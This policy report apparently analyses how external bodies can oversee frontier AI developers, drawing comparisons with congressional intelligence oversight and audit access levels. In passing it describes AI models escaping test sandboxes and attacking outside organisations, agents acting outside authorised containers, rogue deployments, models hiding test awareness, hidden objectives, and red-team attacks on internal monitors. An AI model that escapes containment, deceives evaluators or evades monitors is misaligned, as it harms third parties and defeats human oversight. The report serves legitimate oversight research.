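# Designing external oversight bodies that can scrutinise frontier AI developers

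## What external oversight is and who reviews AI developers now

External oversight of an AI developer means that an outside organisation examines the company's systems, conduct and public claims on behalf of people who cannot do so themselves. This report covers frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The bodies that examine them are government testing centres, a European regulator, a US state, nonprofit evaluators, commercial auditors and committees of legislators. A few of these have statutory authority, while the rest depend on the company's consent.

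All of these reviewers must judge a company that knows far more about its models than any outsider, holds most of the evidence, and may have a newer model running before the review of the old one ends. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 illustrate this imbalance. OpenAI's models got out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's model Claude reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, traces both accounts to the companies' own disclosures.

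### The basic concepts

Social scientists call this a principal–agent problem. A principal gives a job to an agent that has its own interests and that the principal cannot fully monitor. When a government relies on a developer to test whether its own model could help people build weapons, the government is the principal and the developer is an agent with a product to launch. An oversight body that monitors the developer for the public is another agent, and it too can neglect the job or lack the means to do it.

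The most obvious problem is information asymmetry, which means that the overseen party knows more about its own work than the overseer does. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

An overseer has an expertise gap when it cannot use the information it receives. For example, an office might receive every log from a developer's biological-weapons test and still not know whether the testers tested the model hard enough. People often confuse this with information asymmetry, but the difference matters because a duty to disclose does little to close an expertise gap. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, the political scientist Amy Zegart imagines that all secrecy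 vanished and US spy agencies briefed Congress immediately and fully on every programme. She thinks oversight would probably not improve much, partly because legislators would not know what to ask.

Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Private evaluators of AI models already raise this concern. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that many safety research organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of models for their analyses, and sceptics in the industry criticise the evaluator METR for its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Such ties are not evidence that anyone has softened a finding. They are also hard to avoid, since many of the people best able to find faults in a frontier model learned how at a frontier developer. An oversight body that recruits to fill gaps in its expertise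 will therefore usually hire from the companies it reviews.

### Why the oversight of spies is relevant

Political scientists have studied for decades how legislators, mostly generalists, keep control of agencies full of specialists. Reviewing Zegart's book on the subject, Anderson (2011), in *"Eyes on Spies," by Amy B. Zegart*, notes that much of the literature finds Congress doing roughly the right amount of oversight, whether it monitors an agency itself or waits for outsiders to raise the alarm. Zegart claims that intelligence is an exception, and her reasons make it a useful case here. Intelligence work is technical and secret, and hardly anyone outside government watches it closely enough to tell a legislator that something is wrong.

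Zegart illustrates the last of these, which is easy to underrate, by comparing intelligence with farming. Farm interests cluster in particular states, and their organisations give legislators free information and reward them for using it, so a senator from Iowa learns about agriculture whether or not the subject appeals. Intelligence has no such geographic base. Only 1,101 of the 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory dealt with foreign policy of any kind, and intelligence attracts weaker support than foreign policy at large because so much of it is classified. Members rarely bring the knowledge with them either. Only two of the 535 members of the 2009–2010 Congress had ever worked in an intelligence agency.

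Zegart's evidence suggests that the result is neglect. She interviewed more than eighty current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff, and nearly all of them thought oversight was bad and getting worse. In four of five sample years between 1985 and 2005, the intelligence committees held the fewest hearings of fifteen congressional committees. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, including classified sessions, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Over the same two decades, the Senate's intelligence committee considered about six bills a year, while its banking committee considered 161.

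Hearing counts measure attention to oversight but are weak evidence of its quality, because bad oversight produces hearings too, as Anderson points out. Zegart concedes that the counts can also miss successful oversight, since an agency may drop a doubtful plan because it fears a hearing. Still, a committee needs some minimum of attention to do the work well, and a gap of 23 to 104 is wide. The interviews and the counts also support the same conclusion despite having different weaknesses.

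Zegart puts much of the blame for weak intelligence oversight on Congress itself, which has let its two main tools, expertise and control of budgets, weaken in this area because members gain little at elections from maintaining them. This point about the overseer's incentives applies to AI more readily than any detail of committee procedure. Anyone setting up a body to review AI developers should worry at least as much about whether the people in it have a reason to investigate as about what the companies hide.

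### Where the comparison breaks

The largest difference is funding. Congress funds the CIA and can, in principle, cut a programme it dislikes, but no legislature funds Anthropic. An AI overseer therefore lacks one of Zegart's two weapons and needs a substitute, such as fines or control over access to a market. Some companies even pay their own reviewers. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, cite the energy company Enron, whose external auditors failed to uncover and report its fraud, partly because they lacked independence from its management and had incentives not to criticise it.

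Developers are also private companies. A spy agency belongs to the same state as the legislature, and an elected government can dismiss its head. A developer answers to its owners, can refuse a request that the law doesn't require it to meet, and may have its headquarters on a different continent from the body that reviews it.

Overseers of AI developers also have less time to learn about what they are reviewing. The Senate could argue for years over the same spy satellite, so its staff had time to learn what it did, but AI developers replace their models within months. Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before release, roughly what OpenAI's GPT-4 received, and warned that many standard tests go out of date quickly as models improve. A developer on today's schedule could have a successor ready by the time such a review ended. Knowledge of a particular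 model therefore loses value fast, though knowledge of how the company trains, tests and guards its models probably stays useful for longer.

Another difference is that an AI developer may not know what its own model can do, whereas an intelligence agency generally knows what it did and its overseer has to get it to disclose that. Anderljung and colleagues argue that developers are unlikely to find all the important flaws in their systems even if they make a serious effort, because the range of possible behaviour is so large and the systems' inner workings are so hard to interpret. The reviewer therefore has to look for flaws itself as well as get information from the developer, and a body built only to demand documents will miss whatever the company has missed.

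Some differences between AI and intelligence make AI easier to oversee. Once a company releases a model, academics, rivals and ordinary users can all probe it, and anyone whose systems an AI agent has broken into has good reason to complain. Intelligence overseers get little outside help like this. The advantage shrinks for models still in testing and for internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model for its own work. Both of the summer's breaches began in tests, where developers are uncomfortably similar to secret agencies. AI also differs from intelligence in being a major regional industry. Much of the American industry is in California, which gives some legislators strong reasons to learn the subject, but developers have the most to gain from teaching them.

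### Who reviews developers in December 2026

The AI Office in the European Commission, the EU's executive, has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) calculates that 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

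The Office can begin by requesting documents and information under the European Commission's *Article 91*. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a Union-wide risk, it may evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint independent experts for this and request access through an API (the interface through which other software queries a model) or by other technical means, "including source code". A provider that refuses risks a fine. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider reduce a serious risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. None of the three articles requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

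The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches. Stanciuc reports that in early December the Commission was still assessing their replies and could open formal proceedings that month or in January. It is disputed whether the Act covers these breaches, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. The Office's evaluation unit was also small, with 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

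Britain has the opposite problem. The UK AI Security Institute's website lists over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and "priority access to top models". It describes the institute's tasks as research, evaluation and advice. The institute gets access to models before release through voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, Sandle reported for Reuters. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, praises the Security Institute's technical capacity but complains that nothing connects its findings to regulatory action. The group wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August but would not rule out legislation, according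 to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

The American counterpart is CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. It is short of money and authority. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and it has no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In June a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported, so it had no statute of its own at the time. The White House's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had not published it.

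California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets companies design their own ways of managing risk but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence, and it gives state bodies a role in checking their claims. Ziosi (2026) defends this arrangement in *Trust but Verify*, arguing that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that governments need evidence before they can write better rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The approach accepts that companies have more expertise than governments, and its success depends on whether governments can develop enough to verify the companies' claims.

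Private evaluators have only the access that developers grant them. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had serious access when it evaluated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, but OpenAI had no legal duty to provide it. Anderljung and colleagues observe that whoever controls access can veto the scrutiny. Under a White House accord, six companies have pledged to hire one commercial auditor each by 31 December, but the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

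Legislatures are a backstop for all of these. A US congressional committee can subpoena a company's documents and executives, but Congress would have to pass a law to stop a model, and none of the three main federal bills on frontier AI has become law.

| Reviewer | Legal basis | Must developers cooperate? | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, or face fines | Yes: the Commission can seek a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU |
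| UK AI Security Institute | Government body working by voluntary agreement | No | No |
| CAISSI (US) | Commerce Department centre; no statute of its own as of June 2026 | No | No |
| California | State law, SB 53 | Yes, by disclosing risk practices and evidence | No power to block a release |
| METR and other private evaluators | Agreement with the developer | No | No |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary pledge, then a contract with the company | Only as far as the contract goes | The pledges give them no such power |
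| US Congress | Constitution | Yes, under subpoena | Only by passing a law |

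## Deciding what to check and what access that requires

How much access an oversight body needs depends on which claims it wants to test. The design in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) starts with a developer's specific safety claims, which outsiders try to verify or falsify. For each claim, a body can ask what evidence would prove it false, who holds that evidence and how an outsider could get it. The alternative is to accept whatever access the company offers and see what can be learned from it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that auditors can easily end up examining what is most legible instead of what is most risky.

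*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to the model itself. With black-box access, a reviewer can send queries and read the replies, sometimes along with the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). These levels do not cover access to documents, logs and staff, which two of the three claims below mainly depend on.

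### "This model cannot help make a weapon"

To test a claim about what a determined user could get out of the model, reviewers have to try hard to get it themselves. They need subject expertise, test questions the developer has not seen and a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse requests. Reviewers can bring the expertise and questions, but the developer holds the helpful-only version, the safety filters and the results of its own tests.

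A reviewer who can only query the finished model sees the combined effect of its abilities and its safeguards. If the model refuses to explain a step in making a pathogen, the reviewer can't tell from the refusal whether it could have explained it. That hidden ability matters because safeguards can fail, and because a thief who copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could run it without the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of queries may prevent a statistically significant result. Reviewers also need enough time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

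Even with unlimited access, testers could not prove that a system "cannot" do something. A single success would disprove the claim, but repeated failures show only that these testers did not succeed with the methods they used. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a conclusion that a reviewer could defend: in three weeks of testing through an API, the team found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An oversight body should make developers restate their "cannot" claims in this form.

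### "We followed our safety framework"

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which tests it will run and what it will do about the results. Checking whether the developer followed it means examining people's decisions. The developer holds all the evidence, which is in release checklists, records of who approved what, logs of concerns that staff escalated, and the memories of those staff.

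Querying the finished model reveals almost nothing about whether a company followed its own safety policy, because a company can skip half its tests and still release a harmless model, or follow every step and release a dangerous one. To check, reviewers would have to rerun a sample of the company's tests, compare its decision records with the policy and interview people in several departments about how decisions are really made. These checks can expose a company that reported only its favourable results.

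A company may also follow its procedure and reach a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the risks of automating AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of staff about their use of the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. In an updated version of the review, METR noted that the report also relied heavily on unpublished material, including internal tests and monitoring. A reader of the published report could have found holes in the argument but could not have checked the data behind it. Whether a company followed its framework and whether that was enough are therefore separate questions, and an oversight body needs the underlying records to answer both.

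### "No unreleased model is running unsupervised inside the company"

This is the hardest of the three to verify, because it is a claim about everything the company runs. A reviewer with access only to the finished model would not know that the others exist, so they would need a complete list of models and a way to confirm that it is complete. Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, which means tracking a company's computing power to confirm that it was used as the company says. Unexplained use might mean that the company is hiding a training run or has lost track of its own activities. The reviewer would also need logs of what the models did.

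The developer holds most of this evidence but may not have looked at it. Fortune (2026) reports that in the Hugging Face breach, the victim detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, so even a sincere assurance from OpenAI in those days would have been worthless. Outside requests for information have not worked well either. Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic how often in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers (the restricted environments they run in). Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained in a letter of 2 September that the company had neither addressed the question in its reply nor released the logs he wanted.

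Whether an AI is "unsupervised" also needs testing, since a monitor that misses things provides little supervision. METR's *Updates* describe a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in the spring also found several.

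METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has come closest to reviewing the whole claim. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR then assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust, and that this robustness would probably grow substantially within months. This is a useful estimate of what the agents could have done, but it does not establish that no rogue deployment was running.

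### What each level lets a reviewer conclude

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be about a company. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | What the reviewer gets | Example of a supportable conclusion | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | "We found no evidence of this dangerous ability in the time we had" | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
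| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, decision records, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | "We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release rule for this model" | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | "No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size" | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
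| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independent teams; short-notice inspections; verification built into hardware | "The company is complying, even if we assume it is trying to cheat" | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The big step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because up to AAL-2 the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. A reviewer can begin testing the weapons claim at AAL-1, but needs AAL-2 for the framework claim and AAL-3 for the claim about unreleased models. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if serious investment began soon, and judged AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Even AAL-2 is expensive for a public body, since CAISSI's annual budget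 of $10 million would buy at most about ten AAL-2 audits.

Charnock and colleagues use the similar label "AL" more narrowly, for the access an evaluator gets when testing a model for dangerous capabilities. Their scale combines access to the model, information about it and time. AL1, with black-box access and minimal information, supports basic assurance and might suit a minor update. AL2 provides grey-box access and substantial information, which helps evaluators target their tests, and might suit a significant jump in capability. AL3, with white-box access and comprehensive information, probably gives the most accurate assessment, and they suggest it for cases where the decision to deploy depends on the result. They link these levels to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what counts as appropriate.

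The two scales are easy to confuse, and a developer could exploit that by advertising "the highest access level", which covers only access to the model. An evaluator with AL3 access might know a model down to its weights and still not know whether the company followed its framework or what else it was running.

### Whether access changes the findings

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 exercise at Anthropic that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then gave it to four teams who did not know about this objective. Three of the teams found it by examining the model's internals, probing its behaviour and searching its training data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute.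 But How Much?* that a team with the weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to an API did not.

This suggests that a black-box reviewer can miss something important that others find. But the evidence comes from only one API team and one model, and the teams differed in their members as well as their access. The API team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. That limits its use in negotiating access, because a developer may be willing to give one and not the other.

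Goyal and colleagues tried to separate these resources. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to audit a model, and varied the depth of each probe's access to the model, the number of queries it could make and its size. For each combination, they recorded the best score that any probe design achieved, then drew lines connecting combinations with equal scores. Where a line runs from high access and few queries to low access and many queries, an auditor can make up for less of one with more of the other.

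What helped most depended on the task. For estimating a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, more queries and a larger probe helped more than deeper access. For detecting whether a developer had passed off the answer to one query as the answer to another, the depth of access was decisive. For detecting lies by four large language models, only the first step into the model's internals, the hidden layer closest to its output, was crucial. More queries and a larger probe helped modestly. When the probe had not been trained on the kind of lie being tested, a larger probe helped, but deeper access did not always help.

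An oversight body shouldn't take exact quantities from these results, because the fairness and manipulation tests used small classifiers and the probes learned from examples with known answers, which real auditors rarely have. Still, it makes sense that extra queries can compensate for poor access when the reviewer is measuring an average, but help much less when a company doctors the replies. A body that can't get white-box access for a statistical question should ask for more queries and computing power instead of abandoning the check.

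The Hugging Face investigation fell well short of a thorough inquiry. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. The Decoder reports that METR, whose staff took part, had argued that a thorough inquiry needs interviews with staff, complete transcripts or environments, and the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour. METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

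### Why unreleased models and company decisions belong in scope

Many products get their safety tests just before sale. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives car crash tests and choking tests for toys as examples, and points out that the main risk of such products is to the consumer. Unlike a car in the factory, an AI model can harm outsiders before release. OpenAI's models more or less broke into another company's computers during safety testing, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) points out that some of the riskiest behaviour can therefore emerge before release. A mandate limited to released models would not cover that stage.

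Testing the version that a company is about to release has other limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists the possibility that a misaligned model could poison its successor during internal deployment, long before outsiders test either model. Much of the risk also comes from company procedures that don't show up in the model's answers, such as whether monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to an alert.

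Brundage and colleagues describe a related mistake, which they call portfolio blindness. A developer has many models at once, including research versions, partner previews, versions customised for particular customers and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled, but readers would draw the wrong conclusion if a riskier system were running elsewhere in the company.

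There is a reasonable case for overseeing only released models, because they reach far more people, a release is an easy trigger to write into law, and companies would have to show outsiders fewer secrets. But the developer chooses the release date, so it would also choose when oversight begins, and it could use its best model internally for as long as it liked. Existing law already has a similar gap. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues note that the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach therefore did not trigger the requirement.

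A broader mandate needs a trigger other than a model release. METR designed its review of the four developers to recur periodically, regardless of model releases. Brundage and colleagues propose basing the schedule on what is being reviewed, with a deep look at governance once or twice a year, extra reviews after a major training run or serious incident, and automated monitoring for settings that change daily.

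### Putting evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The idea became prominent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered such access to a team like METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the evaluators would verify the company's adherence to its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training processes as well as completed models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September.

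More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded on 18 September with a public letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted companies to embed several organisations with different expertise, give them the same access as the company's own "highly privileged employees", including private conversations with staff, and not retaliate against them, for example through lawsuits. They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and be open about their methods and terms. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish subject only to narrow, time-limited redactions. The signatories called embedding a complement to other oversight, not a replacement. These conditions are sensible, although some of the people setting them stood to benefit, since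 the Forum's members include METR and the auditing institute AVERI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. It wanted to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems, without publishing details that could help competitors or malicious actors. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six-person team has company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require redactions, and it did so heavily in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration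 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November, is narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to others. Its head of frontier assurance said that assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That access may be enough to check a technical claim about a model,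 but it is poorly suited to checking the framework claim, because staff are most likely to mention a skipped step in an internal message or an unplanned conversation.

### What presence costs

Developers' main objection to giving evaluators deep access is security, and it is a fair one. Charnock and colleagues warn that such evaluators could leak ways around a model's safeguards, misuse a helpful-only version or carry know-how from one company to another. Evaluators are also targets themselves, and METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for accessing public models and later probed METR's public-facing infrastructure, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

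Developers can reduce the risk with monitored laptops, supervised reading rooms and temporary accounts, though these take some staff time. Some tests also let both sides keep their secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini without seeing the model's weights, and Google could not see the test questions. The method suits the weapons claim, where the questions can be as sensitive as the model, but the pilot still relied on trust in Google for parts of the process.

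Habituation is harder to guard against. People who share an office with a company's staff may come to regard its habits as normal and stop noticing what would alarm a newcomer. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. This will help the evaluators learn things no document records, but it could also lead them to see things as the company does. The arrangements are too new for anyone to know how strong the effect is. Rotating the examiners and having someone who has never worked inside the company review their conclusions would be simple precautions.

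Dependence on developers has already affected METR's work. In its spring review, METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its information. It admits that its need for good working relationships influenced this choice and made it slower to contest redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for its candour. But Gyges argues that, even apart from its ties to Anthropic, METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, which makes Amodei's comparison with embedded bank supervisors misleading. The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

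Despite these drawbacks, placing staff inside the company is still worthwhile for checking the framework claim and the claim about unreleased models, since outsiders can hardly test either from a distance. Testing the weapons claim depends more on having a good version of the model and enough time than on working inside the company. A sensible body would therefore put a few people inside and leave much of the capability testing to evaluators who have less access and less to lose by displeasing the company.

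### When today's access stops being enough

An access agreement that works now could become inadequate without anyone breaking it. For *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from developers, government, nonprofits and universities. They looked at what overseers can learn from a model's behaviour, its chain of thought and its internal activity, and at how memory designs and training for honesty affect oversight. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. This forecast is based largely on expert judgement, though one part of the problem is already visible.

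Models increasingly notice when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. Evaluators detect this mainly by reading the chain of thought, where models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all speculated that they were being tested. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to conceal this awareness better. A reviewer with only black-box access and the chain of thought could then see good behaviour and no suspicious reasoning, and wrongly conclude that the model was unaware of the test and would behave as well outside it. Looking for this awareness in the model's internal activity requires deeper access, which the current access agreement may not include.

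A mandate that lists particular techniques or types of data will therefore become outdated. The September letter proposes access equal to that of the company's own senior risk assessors, which is better because it expands as the company's tools improve. This approach fails if the company adopts a design that its own staff can't inspect, because the oversight body couldn't inspect it either. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes that affect oversight, and preserve the means of inspection when they design new systems. An oversight body would need those reports while it can still object, before the developer commits to a design.

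## Recruiting and keeping technical expertise

An oversight body with good access to a developer still needs people who can judge what they find. Such people are scarce, and the companies under review pay them far more than governments do. Congress has had a similar shortage of expertise in intelligence oversight for decades. Zegart explains it through the three ways a legislature can gain knowledge of a subject: members bring it with them, learn it while serving on a committee, or get it from their staff.

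### Why Congress knows so little about intelligence

Voters elect many members of Congress who understand farming but almost none who have worked in intelligence. On the armed services committees, a third or more of the members have typically had military experience. A congressional staffer told Zegart that this doesn't make them experts on current issues, but it lets them start asking questions, which then get sharper. Even dated experience therefore seems useful. An appointed AI oversight body has an advantage here because its founders can choose members with technical backgrounds rather than rely on voters to elect them.

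Members who know nothing about the subject when they join can still learn it if they stay long enough. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that learning the basics usually "exhausts half" of a member's eight-year term. Zegart found that between 1975 and 2008, 15 per cent of members of the Senate Intelligence Committee served at least ten years, compared with 31 per cent on Banking and 30 per cent on Armed Services. In the House, the figures were 5 per cent for Intelligence, 23 per cent for Banking and 32 per cent for Armed Services. Most members of the House Intelligence Committee stayed for four years or less, and in one Congress in the early 1990s, 11 of its 19 members were new.

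The ten-year figures are weaker evidence than they look, because both chambers capped service on their intelligence committees at eight years for most of the period and few members could have reached ten. Length of service is also only a rough guide to knowledge. The four-year figure is more worrying. If Graham was right about how long the basics take to learn, most House members left around the time they had learned them, or earlier.

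Staff could have made up for this, but the Senate committee's full-time staff fell from 40 in 1977 to 34 in 2007, while the Armed Services Committee's grew by 59 per cent. In a 1992 article quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee*, Mary Sturtevant, then on the committee's staff, wrote that about a dozen full-time budget staff, serving four committees in the two chambers, reviewed the activities of tens of thousands of people. The subject was so technical that these staff wrote most of the detailed recommendations on which members decided. The way agencies presented their budgets also drew attention to new programmes, so most continuing ones went unscrutinised. A small AI oversight body could just as easily test every new model but never examine a monitoring system that has been running for two years.

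Congress also has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), but for more than forty years it could not audit the CIA and many other intelligence agencies. Zegart says the agencies and the Justice Department insisted on this restriction, while R Street Institute's *Spooks on the Hill* attributes it to the oversight committees. Both accounts could be true if the agencies pressed for the ban and the committees accepted it. About 1,000 GAO employees held top-secret clearances when Zegart wrote, but only 73 held the kind needed for the most sensitive material.

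A 2010 law reaffirmed the auditor's authority over intelligence agencies. The following year, the Director of National Intelligence told agencies to cooperate except on matters related to "intelligence capabilities and activities", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. That exception could cover most of what an auditor would want to see. Before hiring anyone, the founders of an AI oversight body should check whether the government already employs people who have the necessary skills and lack only legal access to the information.

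### The case for and against term limits

From 1977 until at least 2018, the House limited most members of its intelligence committee to four two-year terms. The Senate also had an eight-year limit, but voted to abolish it in October 2004, as the 9/11 Commission had recommended.

Supporters of term limits want to prevent capture, and Congress had reason to worry about it. Before 1976, subcommittees of the armed services committees nominally oversaw the CIA, and many people thought they were too close to the agency to be objective. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shows that a committee can lose its independence even as it becomes expert. According to the Congressional Research Service, it fostered expertise among its members, and many considered it one of the most powerful committees in Congress. But it influenced policy on the uses of atomic energy while also overseeing the agency in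 charge, and Congress abolished it in 1977 partly because of this apparent conflict of interest.

Zegart doubts that the danger of capture explains the term limits on intelligence committee service. The armed services committees face the same danger, yet their members can serve indefinitely, and only five of the 52 committees in the 2009–2010 Congress had term limits. Three major reports in the 1990s, including one by the House Intelligence Committee's staff, recommended ending the limits on intelligence service. Zegart thinks the limits survived because they suit members' careers. A seat on the committee brings no roads or bridges to a member's district, and members can't talk to voters about the work. Term limits ensure that everyone can soon move to a committee more useful to their career. Powerful members had also been avoiding the job. In 1987, 73 per cent of the Senate Intelligence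 Committee's members held one of the chamber's leading posts, but by 2007 only 33 per cent did.

This convincingly explains why the term limits lasted, but it doesn't show that they are useless. A rule that members keep for selfish reasons can still prevent capture. The comparison with defence is also imperfect, because more journalists and interest groups follow defence and might notice a captured committee. Neither side offers a measure of capture. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Zegart that term limits were "stupid". He may have sincerely wanted better-informed overseers, but an agency might also prefer overseers it has known for years.

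### How much experience rotation costs

The loss of experience is easier to estimate than the reduction in capture. Suppose every member needs L years to learn the job and leaves after exactly T years, and new members arrive at a steady rate. Members' lengths of service are then spread evenly between zero and T at any moment. If T is longer than L, the fraction still learning is L/T and the fraction who have finished learning is 1 − L/T. Otherwise, no member has finished learning.

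Graham's estimate puts the learning period, L, at four years. With an eight-year term limit, half the members are past the learning stage at any time. A twelve-year limit raises this to 67 per cent, and a four-year limit reduces it to zero, because members leave just as they finish learning.

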